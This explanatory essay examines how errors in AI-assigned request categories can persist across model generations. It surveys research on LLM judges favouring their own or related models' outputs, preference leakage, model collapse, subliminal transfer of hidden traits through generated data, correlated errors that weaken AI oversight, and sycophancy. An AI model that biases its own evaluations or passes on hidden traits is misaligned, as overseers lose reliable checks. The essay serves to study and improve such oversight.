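If staff weight the test the same way, a model that fails every question on illegal eviction loses one point out of 100 instead of five. If it handles 98% of the other housing questions well, it scores 97.0% rather than the 93.1% that the correct weights would give.

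The model's weakness on eviction requests stays hidden only if staff write the test questions from the category names. If they take real requests from each category instead, the test will include eviction requests misfiled under "moving house", and the model will fail them. The total score would then be about right, although staff might look for the fault in the wrong category.

The error can stay the same, grow or shrink from one model to the next. If the next model also recognises one case in five, illegal eviction gets 100 examples again. If the lack of training makes each model a tenth worse than the last at recognising these requests, the quota falls to 59 after five rounds. If general progress doubles the recognition rate to two in five, the quota rises to 200.

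An error like this could persist for several reasons. The model that checks the labels may make the same mistakes as the one that assigned them. Staff may produce data only for problems that have a named category. Users may change their requests because of how the model answers. Text written by one model can also pass that model's traits on to the next, even if the text never mentions them.

### Checkers that share the labeller's mistakes

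Much of the research on using models as checkers concerns self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text when judging. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this by having Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets. Each model then compared its summaries with those by the other models and by people, and all three tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy above 90%, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

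Some of this apparent favouritism is probably confusion. A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and will sometimes choose its own bad answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer and measuring how much less often the judge chose it. When they applied this control to four earlier studies, about half the results lost statistical significance.

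On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance, a gap of 22.9 points, so some models do favour their own answers.

Later studies have found self-preference bias in other settings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists when judges grade against written criteria and is stronger when a judge recognises its own work.

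Self-preference should matter little when a model sorts requests, because users wrote them, but it matters more when a model grades replies from its own family or checks cluster names it wrote itself. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* is the closest study of taxonomies, and it checks for favouritism only indirectly, by comparing models' scores with people's. Five models built taxonomies of software problems, and models and people scored them on qualities such as clear wording and lack of overlap. On the dataset used to choose the judges, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with two human evaluators about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Llama 4 Maverick agreed with them less than chance would predict, so a judge model still needs testing.

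A model may also favour a student that learned from its writing, a problem known as preference leakage. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against each other. For a pair of students, the leakage score is

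$$\frac12\left(\frac{a_1-m_1}{m_1}+\frac{a_2-m_2}{m_2}\right),\qquad m_i=\frac{a_i+b_i}{2},$$

where *a*ᵢ is student *i*'s win rate when its own teacher judges and *b*ᵢ is its win rate when the other student's teacher judges. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, the score is 20%. These were the averages over two sets of test questions:

| Teachers who also judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
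|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini, so the effect depends heavily on which models a company uses. It also grew with the share of synthetic data in the training set.

In Anthropic's work on relationship advice, Claude similarly wrote and graded the training replies, and a Claude model graded the study's conversations. Leakage could have made Opus 4.7 look less sycophantic than it was. The effect may be small, since the retest compared two Claude models and a general preference for Claude's style would help both.

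The bias is worse if the judge also writes the test. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this mainly in machine translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Models gained one advantage from writing the test texts and another from grading the translations. When each model did both, it ranked itself first. Making the texts more varied removed only part of the bias. A company that has Claude write test questions from clusters and grade the answers should be wary of using that test to compare Claude with other companies' models.

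Even an unbiased judge can't find an error if it doesn't have the relevant text. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a model revise its answers using a judge's feedback. On an instruction-following test, the answers initially met 84% of the requirements, but only 70% after feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions. Telling the model only to revise raised the initial figure to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the failures raised it to 90%. Across the experiments, a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much did not make up for the missing material.

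These experiments concern revisions of single answers, but the same limitation applies to Clio, where only the summarising model reads the conversations.

### Data for named problems only

Model collapse is the decline that can occur when each model learns from the output of earlier ones. Researchers define it in several ways, and the definition closest to the problem with taxonomies is what *Context Collapse* (2026) lists as "coverage collapse". In this form, rare cases disappear from the data and the model can handle only common ones.

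Suppose each model learns about housing from 1,000 examples that its predecessor wrote, and on average one in 500 concerns illegal eviction. The next set has a 14% chance (0.998^1,000) of containing none. A model that learned only from that set would have no examples of illegal eviction, and the subject could stay missing until somebody added it.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirmed that models tend to collapse when each generation's synthetic data replaces the original real data, but found that they did not collapse when the synthetic data accumulated alongside it. In a simplified mathematical version, accumulation kept the error below a fixed limit however many rounds of training there were. Researchers still disagree about how far this holds, and according to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some argue that accumulation only delays collapse and that each round may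 need fresh real data.

A small amount of fresh outside data may not be enough to stabilise a loop. In a single experiment, *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) trained a code model on its own output for five rounds. The model kept 36% of its initial score with no filter, 25% when it trained only on programs that passed an execution check, and 18% when 5% fresh, verified data was added to those programs.

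These results apply only partly to taxonomies. Real conversations still contain the requests about illegal eviction, but the mistake remains if the company keeps the old labels. The company has to relabel the conversations more accurately before the quota can change.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, tested something closer to the whole loop. A language model helped tag each training question with the skills needed to answer it, and a statistical method inferred which skills the model lacked from its right and wrong answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B on accumulated synthetic data, it improved at some skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, but got worse at some weak ones, such as algebra.

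They then generated new questions about the weak skills and kept those on which the model gave several different but plausible answers. This method raised Qwen 3 4B's average score on four tests from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.5% for an established way of generating synthetic questions and 71.9% for human data. The gains are small, but they show that a loop in which a model assigns the categories can improve weak areas.

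In the experiment, a strong outside model checked the answers, and the questions had correct answers, so failures were visible. A chatbot company often lacks these advantages. In the illegal eviction example, the chatbot might help the tenant find a room, and nobody would record a failure.

A company can also look for gaps that its taxonomy has no category for. *Less is Enough* (2026) searched a model's internal representations for features missing from its training data, found 113, and generated examples to fill the gaps. The model's score on a classification task rose from 61.1% to 64.2%. The result comes from a single extra round on one task, but such a search might find illegal eviction without a category for it.

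None of these studies follows a request taxonomy through several generations of models. Researchers could do this with small models. They would hide four fifths of the labels for a known problem, train one model on the resulting quota and another on the correct one, and have each model label the next batch. If the first model recognised the problem less often than the second, that would be direct evidence that the error grows.

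### Users who change their requests

If a chatbot keeps giving poor answers about evictions, tenants may stop asking it about them. The category then shrinks, and the company may reduce the training data for that category when it should increase it. The labels could all be accurate, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

There is some evidence that models change what people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) used simulations to show how feedback between people and models could reduce the diversity of ideas and entrench false beliefs. It also found that the range of concepts in WildChat conversations narrowed around the release of new model versions, which it presents as partial support for the hypothesis.

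The WildChat result is weak evidence that individual users changed, because a new model can also attract different users. New users accounted for most of the change in Bing Copilot use. To find out whether bad answers make tenants stop using its chatbot, a company would have to follow the same accounts after good and bad answers, or ask people who had stopped using it.

### Traits hidden in generated text

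In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed any output that contained anything but numbers. A student model trained on the numbers sometimes developed the same preference.

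The effect was fragile. It appeared when the researchers used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to a model and leaving the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions the student received. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training and in 12.9% when it had none, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect did not appear in Llama 3.1.

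Companies can't dismiss subliminal learning entirely. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but that it can occur between different models if the prompts cover a broad enough range of subjects. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, warn that ordinary checks of the training text would miss the hidden signal. They found traces of it in how the data changes a model during training, which might eventually help companies detect it.

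The effect would matter for taxonomies if a labelling habit spread this way. For example, Claude tends to describe minor faults in strong language, and its successor might pick up that habit from training text about something else. But Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, which are very different from habits of classification. Misfiled requests are a more immediate concern because they can distort the training data without a hidden signal.

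### Corrections from outside the loop

Outside correction can keep a loop from making errors worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that fully closed loops degrade, but that practical systems don't have to be fully closed. The minimum amount of outside correction needed is unknown.

Human labels are the most direct correction. In the eviction example, authorised staff could read 500 random housing requests in about a day. They would find about 25 illegal evictions, of which the labelling model had recognised about five. The estimated share would be 5%, plus or minus about two percentage points, so the quota should be between 300 and 700. Even 300 is three times the quota based on the model's labels. A sample of that size would probably miss much rarer problems, so coverage matters as much as size. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the same point about validation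 data in general.

For an analysis of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025, Anthropic labelled part of WildChat by hand and revised its definitions and prompts until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. This is a sensible way to remove ambiguity, but it can move a definition towards what the model already recognises. Agreement on "illegal eviction" would rise if staff narrowed it to requests that use those words, but the definition would then exclude the request from the tenant whose locks were changed. To prevent this, someone who knows housing law should settle the definition before seeing Claude's labels.

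A labelling model from another company is cheaper but less independent of the first model than it looks. Suppose 500 housing requests concern illegal evictions, and the first model finds 100 of them. A second model that also finds one in five would find about 80 of the remaining 400 if its mistakes were independent of the first model's, but none if both models relied on the same words to identify these requests.

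The evidence suggests that real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even two different kinds of judge from different vendors tended to be wrong on the same cases. Adding judges therefore helps less than their number suggests, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes.

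Adding a judge from another model family still helps to find results that depend on one judge. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that its comparisons between models were stable across judges, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeat GPT-4o mini's judgements of whether replies from AI counsellors were harmful. It found no sign that either judge favoured its own family. But for five of the eight counsellor models, the judges agreed about as often as expected by chance, which is a more serious problem than favouritism. Staff can use such disagreements to choose which conversations to read, though they can conclude much less from agreement.

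Some companies already use an outside model for part of the loop. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that has an external model diagnose its failures, because a model that diagnosed itself "would reinforce its own errors". This precaution is reasonable, but the external model may share some of the same blind spots.

When categories come from laws and policies, staff can set a minimum number of training examples and test questions for illegal eviction even if the labelling model finds no cases. But models often still help write the tests and grade the answers. For the 314 categories in AIR-BENCH 2024, language models drafted the test prompts and people revised them. GPT-4o drafted most of the grading instructions and did the final grading. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce bias, so they compared the grades with human judgements and found good agreement,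 with a kappa of 0.86. The comparison was needed because taking categories from policies does not show whether the grading is right.

Incident reports are better suited to rare, serious failures. A tenant who lost her home after bad advice, or the housing charity that helped her, can describe a harm that no category covers. One well-documented case may justify a new category and a search for similar conversations. But reports can't show how common a problem is, because many people never realise the advice was wrong, and those who do may not complain to an AI company.

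Outside researchers can ask questions that Anthropic's staff would not, and the groups in the 2026 pilot were free to publish unfavourable findings. The company could review their work only for user privacy, information that might help people break its rules, confidential information and accuracy. But Claude answered the questions about each conversation and named the clusters, so the researchers depended on the model whose labels they might have wanted to check. If users donated a few hundred conversations, outside researchers could label them by hand and compare their labels with Claude's.
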